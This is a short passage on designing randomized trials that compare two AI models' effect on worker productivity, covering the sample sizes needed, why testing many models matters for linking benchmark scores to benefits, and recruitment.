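The difference between two good models is usually smaller than the difference between a good model and none, so a trial needs more people or tasks to detect it. METR's first trial had a standard error of about 9 percentage points with 246 tasks. A trial with the same design would need about 1,300 tasks to distinguish an 8% difference in time from chance.

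A trial of two models also shows only whether that particular upgrade helped. To find out whether higher benchmark scores generally bring larger benefits, researchers need to test many models as well as many people. With 13 models, even a correlation of 0.5 between score and benefit could be due to chance. Merali's experiments come closest to such a test, but they relate people's results to computing power and release dates rather than benchmark scores. Adding each model's scores to the same data would be an easy next step.

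Recruiting for a trial that compares two models may be easier than it was for METR's second trial. Developers who refuse to give up AI for half their tasks might still agree to have one of the two models assigned at random.
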